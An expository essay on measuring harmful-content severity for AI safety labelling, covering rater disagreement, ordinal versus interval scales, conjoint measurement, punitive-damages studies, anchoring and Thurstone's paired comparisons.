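# Can the severity of harmful content be measured on one scale across annotators and cultures?

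## What severity labels are and what a shared scale would require

A severity label is a grade for how bad a piece of content is. Companies and researchers who work on AI safety collect these labels for hate speech, violent and sexual material, self-harm and instructions for crime. The grades are usually whole numbers on a short scale, from 0 for harmless content to a top number, often 4, for the most severe. The comment, prompt or image being graded is called the item, and the person or language model grading it is the rater, or annotator. Most projects have several raters grade each item, then combine their grades into one label by taking the mean, median or majority. This step, called aggregation, makes sense only if different raters mean roughly the same thing by a 3.

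In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) showed crowd workers an image that a text-to-image model had made from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping". The workers rated how harmful or offensive they found it on a five-point scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("completely"). When asked for reasons, 28 raters ticked violence and four ticked "not harmful". One rater commented that the picture "Shows a man covered in blood", while another pointed out that the description mentions paint.

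Suppose three raters give this picture 1, 2 and 4. The mean is 2.33, the median is 2, and no rating has a majority. A platform that hides everything with an average of 2 or more would hide the picture, while one that hides only what most raters score 3 or higher would leave it up.

The three raters may see the picture the same way and differ only in their thresholds, meaning how severe an item has to be before they choose a higher label. The rater who gave 4 may instead have seen blood where the rater who gave 1 saw paint. They may also have answered different questions. Wang and colleagues asked raters separately how harmful they found an image themselves and how harmful other people would find it, and 79% of raters gave higher scores on average for other people. A rater asked only "how harmful" has to choose one of those readings. Some raters also took distorted faces for signs of harm,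 and some graded the prompt along with the picture. Finally, one of the three may have made a mistake. More raters would average out the mistakes, and a statistical correction for strictness could adjust for the thresholds, but neither would help when raters grade different things.

### Where the numbers go

The least demanding use of severity labels is sorting. Microsoft's *Public Preview* (2023) of Azure AI Content Safety, a commercial filter for text and images, advertised severity scores as a way for businesses to "limit and prioritize what content moderators need to review". A team that reviews the worst items first needs to know only which items are worse. Numbers that give only this order form an ordinal scale. Changing the labels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 to 0, 1, 2, 3, 40 would leave the queue in the same order. Microsoft also lets customers set a cut-off at low, medium or high, and the filter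 flags everything at that level or above. A cut-off also needs only order, provided everybody agrees where each level begins.

Developers of safety classifiers, the models that screen what users ask and what chatbots answer, rely more heavily on the numbers. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts content into five tiers from benign to extreme and gives each tier 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A platform then chooses its strictness by setting the cut-off at 20 (strict), 40 (moderate) or 60 (loose). In training, the classifier loses reward in proportion to its distance from the target score, so scoring an item 20 points too high is penalised as much as scoring it 20 points too low. This treats severity as an interval scale, on which differences are comparable. Celsius is an interval scale because, although its zero and unit are conventions, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals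 the step from 20 to 30. The scoring rubric makes the five tiers equally wide by convention, which doesn't show whether raters would find them equally far apart.

Reward models put still more weight on the number. They score a chatbot's answers during training, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score higher. At OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, described a reward for GPT-5 that multiplies helpfulness by safety, each between 0 and 1:

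r = h × s

A compliant answer gets s = 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and borderline, low-severity violations fall in between. Suppose a borderline answer has h = 0.9 and s = 0.5, and a more cautious answer has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Multiplying h by s gives rewards of 0.45 and 0.60, so training favours the cautious answer. If the borderline answer's s is 0.8 instead, its reward rises to 0.72 and training favours it, even though it still ranks as less safe than the cautious answer.

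Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, start from the premise that safety depends on cultural norms, law and the organisation's policy rather than a universal standard. Their reward model takes the policy in force as input along with the conversation. To train it, they need stricter and laxer versions of each policy. They have a language model rank kinds of violation from most to least severe, write versions that forbid more or fewer of these kinds, starting with the most severe, and keep only pairs of versions that pass a statistical test of strictness. What is forbidden therefore varies between policies, but within a category the method still starts from a single severity ranking.

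Finally, evaluators of image models count how many outputs exceed a severity cut-off. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, had eight annotators grade 1,500 generated images as safe, mild, moderate or extreme, with at least four votes per image, and used the mean vote as the ground truth. Among images from stereotype prompts, 43.6% contained harmful stereotypes if "mild" counts as unsafe, and 32.0% if it counts as safe. The choice matters less for gore, where the figures are 89.2% and 85.2%. Giakoumoglou and colleagues describe both cut-offs as conservative in different parts of the paper.

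### How current scales word their levels

Giakoumoglou and colleagues told their annotators to weigh both graphicness ("How explicit, severe, or detailed is the depiction of this content?") and intent, meaning whether the image seems to depict or promote the content deliberately. Microsoft's *Harm categories*, which documents the Azure filter, also has four levels for images. The two scales for violence compare as follows.

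| Level | Giakoumoglou and colleagues | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | "No elements related to violence or gore" | Violence-related imagery in a general sense |
| Mild / Low | Related elements, but "the connection requires interpretation" | Real or fictional violence "with low gore" |
| Moderate / Medium | Clearly present, enough to cause some viewers discomfort | "moderate graphic violence and violent acts aimed at an identified target" |
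| Extreme / High | Extremely graphic, "very likely to cause distress to a viewer" | Explicit, detailed depictions "in high gore" |

The academic scale uses different criteria for different levels. "Mild" depends on how sure a viewer can be that the image contains any violence, while "extreme" depends on how much the image would upset somebody, so an image with slight but unmistakable violence has no obvious place. The man under the red paint would probably count as mild, however gory the image looks, because seeing violence there takes interpretation. On Microsoft's scale, his label would depend on whether the rater takes him to be asleep or dead, since Microsoft lists a "Sleeping or laying pose" under safe and a "Crime or death scene" under medium.

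For text, Microsoft uses eight severity levels, 0 to 7. For customers who want only four, it merges neighbouring levels and reports them as 0, 2, 4 and 6, so the gaps of two come from the merging. Microsoft's technical reference, *Content Safety Service*, describes only an order: "The value increases with the severity of the input content." Even the order needs some explaining, because the text definitions for hate place positive characterisation or protection of an identity group at level 2, above neutral uses of the same vocabulary at level 1.

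*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) is more detailed, with a separate rubric for each of 11 topics. The rubrics combine seven features of a chatbot's response into one level from 0 to 4, including its intention, its attitude to the harm, how graphic it is, and whether it affects individuals or whole groups. Under privacy invasion, discussion is level 1, general instruction level 2, detailed instruction level 3 and actionable instruction level 4. The impact also changes from individual at level 3 to collective at level 4. Actionable instructions for exposing one person therefore match level 4 on type of instruction but level 3 on impact, and the rater has to decide which counts for more.

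Yin and colleagues also checked whether a classifier's confidence could stand in for severity. The probability that a model assigned to "unsafe" was only weakly related to the severity of the response. This is a problem for any score that combines the two. The safety score for GPT-5, for example, gives 0 to violations that are either severe or definite, so a trivial violation that is beyond doubt gets the same score as a grave one that is hard to establish.

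### Judged severity and the harm an item does

Microsoft defines severity by "the severity of the consequences of showing the flagged content". For requests for help with wrongdoing, Yuan and colleagues ask whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Both definitions concern events that raters don't see, so raters have to predict them from the item, often for people quite unlike themselves.

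Judged severity can therefore differ from actual harm. A threat that every rater grades 4 does no damage if nobody reads it, while a stereotype graded 1 may do a good deal of damage if millions of people see it every week. Raters could agree perfectly on a scale and all be wrong about consequences, and researchers might be able to measure the damage well for content on which raters disagree. In labelling work, a shared severity scale is a scale of judgements, so agreement on it is little evidence that those judgements predict harm.

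### Applying a policy or giving an opinion

What raters would need to have in common depends on their instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply a written policy, from descriptive annotation, in which they give their own view. Plainer names for these are guideline-based and perception-based labelling.

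Röttger and colleagues showed the difference with 60 annotators in three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" A second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the same question as the second group but had only a short definition. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is unanimity), was 0.20 for personal feeling, 0.78 with detailed guidelines and 0.15 in the control group. The control result matters most for practice because the formal question and short definition left people applying their own standards, with no gain in agreement. The labels were yes or no, so the experiment doesn't show how well guidelines would align raters on a graded scale.

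Guideline-based labels use a scale defined in a written document. If raters disagree, either someone has misread the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. A shared scale requires only that raters apply the same rules in the same way, even if they disagree with those rules. Perception-based labels have no such document, so a shared scale would have to exist in the raters' own perceptions. Disagreement may then reflect a real difference between raters rather than an error.

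Guidelines also leave some disagreements unresolved. The red-paint picture is one of 1,000 images that *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) drew from a larger collection, giving priority to those on which the original submitter and five policy-trained raters had split most evenly. The 637 crowd raters who then graded the set reached a reliability of only 0.24, but because the images were chosen for controversy, this is weak evidence of how well raters agree on ordinary content. Giakoumoglou and colleagues used guidelines for each category and got kappas of about 0.85 for violence and sexual content and about 0.6 for hate speech and stereotypes. All eight of their annotators had a Greek cultural background, so these higher figures do not show that raters elsewhere would read the same guidelines the same way.

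### Five claims in one

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, put the common assumption into symbols. Each item i has a true severity Vᵢ. This is a latent construct: nobody observes it, and analysts have to infer it from the pattern of responses. Rater j perceives it through a function of their own,

Vᵢⱼ = fⱼ(Vᵢ)

and the more severe the item looks to that rater, the likelier the rater is to give it a label of k or higher, for every k. For trained raters fⱼ stands for the guidelines, for crowd raters it stands for lived experience. Mishra and colleagues assume that V has a single dimension. They expressly decline to assume that different raters' perceptions sit on one calibrated scale.

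Anyone who averages severity labels across raters and countries and trains a model on the result assumes a shared scale. That assumption combines five claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

1. Severity has quantity as well as order, so that one can compare the step from 1 to 2 with the step from 3 to 4. Judgements of such steps that contradict one another, so that no spacing of the items fits them all, would refute this.
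2. Severity is one dimension. This fails if predicting how raters respond takes two or more separate orderings, for instance one by gore and another by hostile intent.
3. Analysts can remove differences in rater threshold. If raters still disagree, repeatably, about which of two items is worse after a correction for strictness, then thresholds were not the whole difference.
4. The scale is the same across cultures. Counter-evidence would be items that draw systematically different labels from raters in two countries who perceive the same underlying severity.
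5. One number per item suffices for training. Ratings of 1, 2 and 4 have the same mean as ratings of 2, 2 and 3, and the claim is false if a model that learns from the spread handles such items better than a model that learns from the mean alone.

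## Whether the steps between severity levels have a size

Suppose three raters grade two items on a severity scale that runs up to 4. Item X gets 1, 1 and 4, and item Y gets 2, 2 and 3. Y has the higher mean, 2.33 against 2, so a system that ranks by means treats Y as worse. Then the project changes only the number assigned to the top label, from 4 to 10. The order of the labels and the raters' judgments are the same, but X's mean is now 4 while Y's is still 2.33, so X ranks as worse. The medians, 1 for X and 2 for Y, do not change.

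One can work out exactly when the ranking flips. Write s₁ to s₄ for the numbers attached to the four labels. Then

mean(Y) − mean(X) = [2(s₂ − s₁) − (s₄ − s₃)] / 3

If three raters give item X the labels 1, 1 and 4 on a four-level scale, and give item Y the labels 2, 2 and 3 in the same order, two of them find Y one step worse and the third finds X one step worse. The mean ranks Y higher as long as the step from 3 to 4 is less than twice the step from 1 to 2. With the usual numbers both steps are 1, so Y ranks higher. If the top level is numbered 10 instead of 4, the last step is 7 and X ranks higher. The mean therefore assumes that steps at different places on the scale have comparable sizes, and that one rater's step counts as much as another's. A median of three labels needs only their order. With an even number of raters, the usual median averages the two middle labels, so it also depends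 on the sizes of the steps.

Many comparisons of means come out the same under any numbering that keeps the labels in order. For example, an item with labels 2, 3 and 4 always has a higher mean than one with 1, 2 and 3. More generally, one item's mean is always at least as high as another's if, for every label, at least as large a share of its raters chose that label or a higher one. X and Y do not meet this condition, because all of Y's raters chose 2 or more but only X has a 4. The rankings that can change with the numbering therefore tend to involve items that some raters find grave and others find harmless, like the picture of the man under red paint.

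### From order to quantity

In the 1940s, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how far one can change the numbers without changing what they represent. The statistician David Hand explains the reasoning in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996). Inches and centimetres represent length equally well, so analysts should use only statistics that remain valid when one legitimate version of a scale is switched for another. On a nominal scale the numbers are just names, so any one-to-one relabelling is legitimate. An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the order, an interval scale allows only x′ = ax + b, with a above 0, and a ratio scale, such as length, allows only a change of unit (x′ = ax). The table of Stevens's types in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists the hardness of minerals as ordinal and pairs ordinal scales with the median, while the arithmetic mean first appears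 at the interval level.

An analyst can use this classification to decide what to do with an interval scale, but not to find out whether they have one. For length, this can be checked directly, because two rods laid end to end are as long as the sum of their lengths, but two insults can't be combined this way. Some critics concluded from such difficulties that psychological measurement was impossible. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, call that conclusion a mistake and describe how social scientists trained in physics and mathematics set out to adapt the physical models.

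Additive conjoint measurement, which Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964, is the best-known result of that effort. It obtains a quantity from judgements of order alone, provided the items vary in two respects. For example, violent images might show a bruise, a deep cut or a severed limb, each as a cartoon, a painting or a photograph. Raters compare the nine images in pairs and say only which is worse. The method then tests whether each injury and each degree of realism can be given a number so that the sums of the two reproduce the raters' order.

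For that to work, the judgements must first form a consistent ranking: if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. The two respects must also be independent, so that if a cut is worse than a bruise in a cartoon, it is worse in a painting and a photograph too. The third condition, double cancellation, is the one that concerns distances. Suppose a rater makes these two judgements:

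- a painted bruise is worse than a cartoon cut;
- a photographed cut is worse than a painted severed limb.

By the first judgement, going from cartoon to painting adds more severity than going from bruise to cut. By the second, going from painting to photograph adds more than going from cut to severed limb. If these gaps add up as lengths do, going from cartoon to photograph must add more than going from bruise to severed limb, so the rater must find a photographed bruise worse than a cartoon severed limb. But a rater could easily accept the first two judgements and reject the third, and then no numbers assigned to injuries and levels of realism would add up to fit that rater's answers.

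Two further conditions concern how finely the items vary. A change in one respect must be able to be offset by a suitable change in the other, and enough smaller steps must be able to cover any gap. If all the conditions hold, the numbers form an interval scale, because only their zeros and common unit can be chosen freely.

Raters sometimes contradict themselves, so a single violation could be a slip, and distinguishing slips from a real failure takes repeated judgements and statistical analysis. Passing the test would not show that the labels are evenly spaced. Severity could be a quantity, and label 2 could still cover a much narrower range of it than label 4.

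### Michell's objection and two replies

Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, has argued since the 1990s that psychologists usually skip this stage, assuming that an attribute is quantitative and going straight to building the instrument. In his view, whether an attribute is quantitative is an empirical question, and the answer may be no, because an attribute can have an order without having distances between its levels. He partly blames Stevens, who defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events by a rule, since any consistent coding meets that definition. *FlexGuard*'s five tiers of 20 points each would qualify, but for Michell the points would measure nothing until somebody had tested whether severity has the structure that equal tiers imply.

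One reply comes from the realist view of latent variables defended by Denny Borsboom, a Dutch methodologist. On this view, the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in people's responses. A statistical model specifies this relationship, for instance how the chance of a high label rises with severity, and researchers can reject the model if the responses don't fit. They therefore test the assumption that severity is a quantity together with the rest of the model. Such a model also allows for error, which the conditions of conjoint measurement do not.

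A model that fits the data doesn't determine the spacing between severity levels. An analyst can replace each item's severity with its cube and redraw the response curves to match. The new model predicts the same labels with the same probabilities, but the distances between items are different. Analysts get a definite spacing by requiring the curves to have a particular shape. If that shape fails for many items at once, that is evidence against it, so the requirement has some empirical content. A simple shape that fits makes one spacing convenient, but a critic like Michell can still ask why severity itself should have that spacing.

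Other researchers think this demand is too strict. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that Stevens's categories have governed social statistics for almost 50 years despite unanswered criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. On the pragmatic view, a scale is good enough if it works. People found thermometers useful long before anyone had a satisfactory theory of temperature. Similarly, a platform has little reason to wait for a proof of double cancellation if its averaged labels lead moderators to the posts they need to see.

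That seems right when researchers can check the result against something other than the labels, such as whether moderators removed the post. It is much weaker when the check uses the same numbers. A classifier's average distance from a 0-to-100 target depends on the spacing built into that target, so a good score doesn't show that the spacing is right. Similarly, a chatbot's success at maximising GPT-5's multiplied reward is no evidence that borderline answers deserved the safety scores they got.

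### Asking people for the sizes directly

Psychologists have also tried asking people for the distances between levels. In magnitude estimation, an experimenter plays a tone and tells the listener to call its loudness a number such as 10, known as the modulus. The listener should then give 20 to a tone that sounds twice as loud and 5 to one that sounds half as loud. The scale has a real zero and no upper limit, unlike a category scale such as 0 to 4, which has fixed ends, each with a verbal description.

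Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, list findings from decades of such experiments. People agree fairly well on ratios. Their numbers for any one stimulus have a long upper tail, and the spread grows roughly in proportion to the average, whereas on category scales the spread is almost unrelated to the average. The two kinds of scale are generally related by a power function. For example, if magnitudes were the squares of category ratings, ratings of 1, 2 and 3 would correspond to magnitudes of 1, 4 and 9. The order would be the same, but the equal steps would become steps of 3 and 5.

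The criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang applied the technique to crime in *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964). They wanted an index that weighted offences by seriousness, so that a city with many petty thefts would not look worse than one with many killings. Police officers, juvenile court judges and students rated descriptions of offences, and Sellin and Wolfgang turned the ratings into weights that could be added together, with 26 for a death and 1 for a minor injury.

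Adding the weights makes 26 minor injuries as serious as one death. The sociologist Robert Merton had already doubted in 1961 that such sums made sense: "Is one homicide to be equated with ten petty thefts? 100? 1000?" He thought people sense that the two can't be measured on the same scale, and that social problems have no strict common denominator. His view is close to a denial of the conjoint condition that enough small steps must cover any large one. Someone who thinks no number of thefts is as serious as a killing can still easily rank the two.

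Gottfredson (1981), in *Exploring the Dimensions of Judged Offense Seriousness*, quotes Merton and adds his own criticism that Sellin and Wolfgang, like everyone else who had made a major attempt to scale seriousness, assumed it was a single homogeneous dimension, and that nobody had tested this systematically. He collected ratings of 162 offences on a scale from 1 to 15 and kept those of 1,024 undergraduates. He chose categories over magnitude estimation partly because earlier studies had found that the two methods put offences in the same order. This agreement justifies the choice if only the order matters, but it doesn't show that either method measures the distances between offences correctly.

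Gottfredson did not assume the 15 steps were equal either. His raters' answers bunched modestly at the ends of the scale, so he rescaled them by the method of successive intervals, which estimates the width of each category from the spread of the ratings. On the new scale, forging and cashing a cheque scored 0.64, robbing a bank with a weapon 1.24, and killing a stranger on impulse 2.59. The gap between the robbery and the killing is a little over twice the gap between the forgery and the robbery. Because the zero on this scale is arbitrary, the scores don't show that the killing is four times as serious as the forgery. Sellin and Wolfgang do claim that their weights support such ratios.

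### Outrage in points and in dollars

The clearest comparison of response formats comes from research on punitive damages, the money a civil jury can add to compensation to punish a defendant. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) found that people largely agreed about how outrageous a defendant's conduct was and how severe the punishment should be, but their dollar awards were far more erratic. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the same study for lawyers.

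The researchers recruited 899 people eligible for jury service from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and paid them $35 each. Exxon Corporation helped fund the work. The participants read short cases in which an injured customer had sued a firm. Each of the ten basic cases was written with both a medium-sized and a large firm, and four also varied the severity of the injury, which made 28 versions. Each participant judged one version of each case and was told to assume that the customer had already received $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was and a second rated how much the firm should be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group named a sum in dollars.

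Sunstein and colleagues averaged the punishment ratings within groups defined by sex, ethnicity, income and age, then compared the averages across the 28 cases. The correlations between groups ran from .96 to .99. Women rated the cases somewhat more severely than men, by 0.37 points on punishment and 0.52 on outrage, but ranked them almost identically. Sunstein and colleagues point out that individuals within each group still differed considerably, which averaging conceals.

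They simulated juries to see how much a verdict would depend on who served. For each case they drew 12 responses at random and took the median as the jury's verdict. They did this 60 times for all 28 cases and each type of response, then correlated the sets of verdicts. The last column of the table, from the later paper by Kahneman and colleagues, gives the share of the variation in individual responses that comes from differences between the cases. The rest comes from differences between people and from noise.

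| Response | Correlation between juries of 12 | Correlation between juries of 30 | Variation due to the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | .87 | .95 | 29% |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | .89 | .97 | 49% |
| Dollars | .42 | .80 | 6% |

In the case of Joan, with a severe injury and a large firm, the median jury awarded $2 million, but the 95% range was $500,000 to $15 million. These juries never deliberated. Sunstein and colleagues used the median in place of deliberation because research on group decisions suggests that it predicts verdicts well, though they note that real discussion might push awards further apart. They also warn that people may agree less about other matters, such as civil rights cases, than about defective products. Hate speech seems closer to civil rights cases.

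### Scaling without a modulus

Sunstein and colleagues attribute the scatter in dollar amounts to a missing reference point. Money has a real zero and no upper limit, so naming a sum is a form of magnitude estimation. But nobody tells jurors what a standard case is worth, so each juror picks a private reference value, or modulus. If one person gives 200 to a case, another gives it 10, and both find a second case two and a half times as bad, they should give the second case about 500 and 25. Their numbers differ by a factor of 20 even though they agree on how much worse the second case is, and an average of the two mostly reflects the first person.

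If this is the explanation, taking logarithms should help, because it turns a constant factor between two people into a constant difference and shortens the long upper tail. Kahneman and colleagues found that the share of variation due to the cases rose from 6% to 42% when they took logarithms of the awards, and to 51% when they replaced each person's awards with ranks. For punishment ratings, the share was 58% after the same ranking. People who answered in dollars therefore agreed on which cases were worse nearly as much as people who answered in points.

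The distances between cases are another matter. These three cases from Sunstein and colleagues' results all involve a medium-sized firm.

| Case | Average punishment rating | Median jury award |
|---|---|---|
| Jack (severe injury) | 1.07 | $45,000 |
| Susan | 3.03 | $225,000 |
| Joan (severe injury) | 5.03 | $900,000 |

The gap between Jack and Susan is practically the same as the gap between Susan and Joan in points (1.96 against 2.00), but in dollars the second gap is nearly four times the first ($675,000 against $180,000). In ratios, the first gap is larger, because Susan's award is five times Jack's and Joan's is four times Susan's. The order of the cases is the same on all three measures.

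People agreed more closely on ratings than on dollar awards, but that doesn't show that the distances between ratings are the ones to trust. Two people who use a scale from 0 to 6 can never be more than 6 points apart, while two people who name sums can be millions of dollars apart. The groups' average ratings would also still have correlated very highly if the researchers had counted the top rating as 8 instead of 6. The size of the firm affected the awards but neither kind of rating. That can't explain the mismatch in the table, though, because all three firms are medium-sized.

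Sunstein and colleagues fitted a curve that converts bounded punishment ratings into dollars, and used it to predict the typical award among everyone who had judged a case in dollars. In 25 of the 28 cases, predictions from juries that rated punishment came closer to that figure than the sums other juries named directly, and in the median case their error was less than half as large. The ratings reliably ordered the cases, but the curve determined how far apart they were. Somebody has to choose that curve, and they suggest deriving it either from the public's dollar judgements or from experts' views of what a given sum would do to a firm.

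### Ratings depend on the other items in view

Even on a scale with a fixed top and bottom, the distance between the same two cases can change depending on what else the rater has read. Participants in the punitive-damages study judged their first case alone, before they opened a booklet with the other nine. Cases that people judged alone got ratings nearer the middle, while comparison made serious cases look more serious and mild ones milder.

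Judging items side by side can even reverse their order of severity when they are of different kinds. Kahneman and colleagues report an experiment in which 114 people set punitive damages for a business fraud, for an injury to a child caused by a faulty safety cap, or for both. People who saw only one case set higher damages for the fraud (a median of $5 million) than for the injury ($2 million). Of those who saw both, 75% set higher damages for the injury, and the medians were $2.5 million for the injury and $0.5 million for the fraud. They also mention similar effects in ratings of outrage and punishment.

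Their explanation is that people judge a thing against others of its kind. Most people would say that a bald eagle is big and a subcompact car is not, even though the car is larger. Similarly, a rater who spends a month on financial scams may well use the whole severity scale for scams, and a rater who spends a month on footage of assaults may do the same for assaults. A project that pools their ratings has no evidence that a 3 from one rater stands for the same severity as a 3 from the other.

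### Fixed examples as anchors

If ratings scatter because raters have different private reference points, the obvious remedy is to give everyone the same ones. A labelling guide can show raters an example image for each severity level. Kahneman and colleagues propose something similar for environmental damage. Experts would build a small set of benchmark scenarios toward which the public has similar attitudes, attach a dollar value to each, and ask people to compare a new case with them.

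Reference points, even poor ones, strongly affect people's numerical judgments. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, visitors to a San Francisco museum first said whether California's tallest redwood was taller or shorter than a given height, and then estimated its height. Those given 180 feet guessed 282 on average, and those given 1,200 feet guessed 844. Reference points also affected how much people would pay to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills. The average was about $20 after a question that included $5, and $143 after one that included $400.

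Bavli and Mozer (2019), in *The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering*, tested anchors in two online experiments, with 5,458 and 2,521 participants in the final samples. Participants read about a carmaker that concealed an airbag defect, or about a woman dying of cancer after a company dumped waste in a river, and named a sum for punitive damages or for pain and suffering. Some received no guidance, while others saw what juries had awarded in similar cases, given as an average, a range or a list of five sums. Bavli and Mozer varied the spread of these earlier awards and, in some conditions, set them too low or too high.

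The anchors moved answers closer to the typical award of people without guidance. In the first experiment this happened in every condition, even when the earlier punitive awards were a tenth of what they should have been. Bavli and Mozer got similar results when they capped the highest tenth of awards and when they used absolute error instead of squared error. These checks matter because squared error in dollars depends heavily on a few enormous awards, so almost any anchor that discourages those will look accurate.

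As expected, guidance that was too low led to lower awards than accurate guidance did, and guidance that was too high led to higher ones. When the guidance was a set of earlier punitive awards ranging from $10,000 to $10 million, the middle half of the answers was more spread out than with no guidance. Narrower sets in the second experiment reduced the spread throughout.

These anchors were sums of money without descriptions of the earlier cases, so participants could copy a number but could not compare the conduct. Anchors in a labelling guide are described or visible items, which should be more informative. Bavli and Mozer cite an earlier experiment on pain and suffering that is somewhat closer to a labelling guide, because it gave people example awards from similar cases. The examples reduced the variation with little or no distortion of the amounts, while a cap on awards did poorly and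 sometimes increased both the variation and the size of awards. These results all concern money awards, which vary much more than ratings on a five-point scale, so the gain for severity labels is likely to be smaller.

Better agreement after anchoring is weak evidence that raters perceive severity alike, because people also move towards anchors that are wrong. Anchoring does make the labels more consistent, which may be all a project needs for guideline-based labelling. A rater with examples for levels 2 and 3 can place a new image by asking whether it is worse than the first and less bad than the second. Both are judgements of order, so they don't measure the distance between the examples, which was set by whoever numbered them.

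## Building a scale from judgements of which item is worse

A rater who only has to say which of two items is worse doesn't need a threshold. If one rater finds everything a little more severe than another does, the two still pick the same item from each pair. Comparisons avoid the problem of strict and lenient raters, but a single comparison gives only an order. In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed a way to also get distances from the share of people who choose each item. His *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* explains the idea with three crimes. Suppose 90% of people say that crime A is worse than crime B, but only 55% say that B is worse than C. Then A should be much further from B than B is from C.

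### From percentages to distances

Thurstone's model assumes that an item doesn't look equally severe every time somebody judges it. Impressions of item k vary around a mean, also written k, and follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with standard deviation σₖ, the item's spread. Item a has its own mean and spread. A rater who compares the two has one impression of each and picks whichever seems worse at that moment. The difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal, with mean k − a and standard deviation √(σₖ² + σₐ²). Item k looks worse whenever this difference is above zero, so

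P(k worse than a) = Φ[(k − a) / √(σₖ² + σₐ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal function, the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value.

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone gives that name to the general formula, which also allows the two impressions to be correlated, since someone in a tolerant mood may find both items milder than usual. The version above sets that correlation to zero. The simplest version, Case V, also assumes that every item has the same spread. The square root is then the same for all pairs and can serve as the unit, so an analyst can look up each distance in a table of the normal curve. A share of 90% gives a distance of 1.28 units and a share of 55% gives 0.13, so A is about ten times as far from B as B is from C.

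Thurstone warned against assuming that spreads are equal without testing it. In an example from *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, specimen B has one and a half times the spread of A, and C has one and a half times the spread of B. In that case, 71% of people can put B above A and 71% can put C above B, even though the distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B. Severity scales face the same risk, because an ambiguous image such as the man under red paint probably has a wider spread than an explicit one.

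The other standard model comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, set it beside Thurstone's. It replaces the normal curve with the logistic curve. If sᵢ and sⱼ are the severities of two items,

P(i worse than j) = e^sᵢ / (e^sᵢ + e^sⱼ)

and the distance between them is the natural logarithm of the odds. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1, and the logarithm of 9 is 2.20.

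| Share who find the first item worse | Distance, Thurstone (equal spreads) | Distance, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 4.60 |

The two models use different units, so only the proportions between distances matter. These are nearly the same up to 90% agreement but differ beyond it. Moving from 90% to 99% covers less distance than moving from 50% to 90% in Thurstone's model, but more in Bradley and Terry's. The spacing for pairs on which almost everybody agrees therefore depends on which model the analyst picked.

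Both models predict that distances between items add up, and this prediction can fail. If A is 1.28 units above B and B is 0.13 above C, then A is 1.41 above C, and 92% of people should find A worse than C. Bradley and Terry's model also gives 92%. If only 80% find A worse, no placement of the three items on a line fits the answers. In *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, Thurstone made this additivity a condition for calling anything a measurement. The condition resembles double cancellation in conjoint measurement but allows for people who contradict themselves.

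### Nineteen offences in Chicago

For the 1927 study, 266 students at the University of Chicago compared 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, in all 171 pairs. They underlined the more serious offence in each pair, and if the two seemed equal, they had to guess. They had a sheet of definitions because some students in trial runs hadn't known all the terms. For each pair, Thurstone converted the percentage of students who judged one offence more serious than the other into a distance. He then placed each offence on the scale by combining its distances from all the others, and put vagrancy, the least serious, at an arbitrary zero.

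All four sex offences (rape, seduction, adultery and abortion) ranked above every property offence. Rape also ranked above homicide, although 56% of the students judged homicide worse when they compared the two directly. Thurstone suggested that the data might be unreliable here. This is just about possible, because the margin of error with 266 students is about six percentage points either way.

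He then estimated a separate spread for each offence and used the results to predict the original percentages. Seduction had a scale value of 2.273 and a spread of 0.438, and forgery had 1.562 and 0.613:

(2.273 − 1.562) / √(0.438² + 0.613²) = 0.711 / 0.753 = 0.94

Since Φ(0.94) is 0.83, about 83% of the students should have called seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. Some predictions missed by 6 or 7 percentage points and a few by 8 or 9. Chance alone would produce one or two misses that large among 171 pairs, so the fit is about as good as a sample of this size allows. The fit could also have been poor, because only 19 scale values and 19 spreads have to account for 171 percentages.

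### Disagreement as distance

The formula describes one person who judges the same pair many times and sometimes changes their mind. The Chicago students judged each pair only once, so Thurstone treated the 266 of them as one person judging 266 times, which he called "a weak point in the argument". The 82% for seduction could mean that every student, if asked repeatedly, would have chosen seduction about four times in five. It could equally mean that 82% were certain seduction was worse and 18% were certain forgery was. In that case the distance between the offences reflects how divided the students were, and perhaps none of them perceived a gap of that size.

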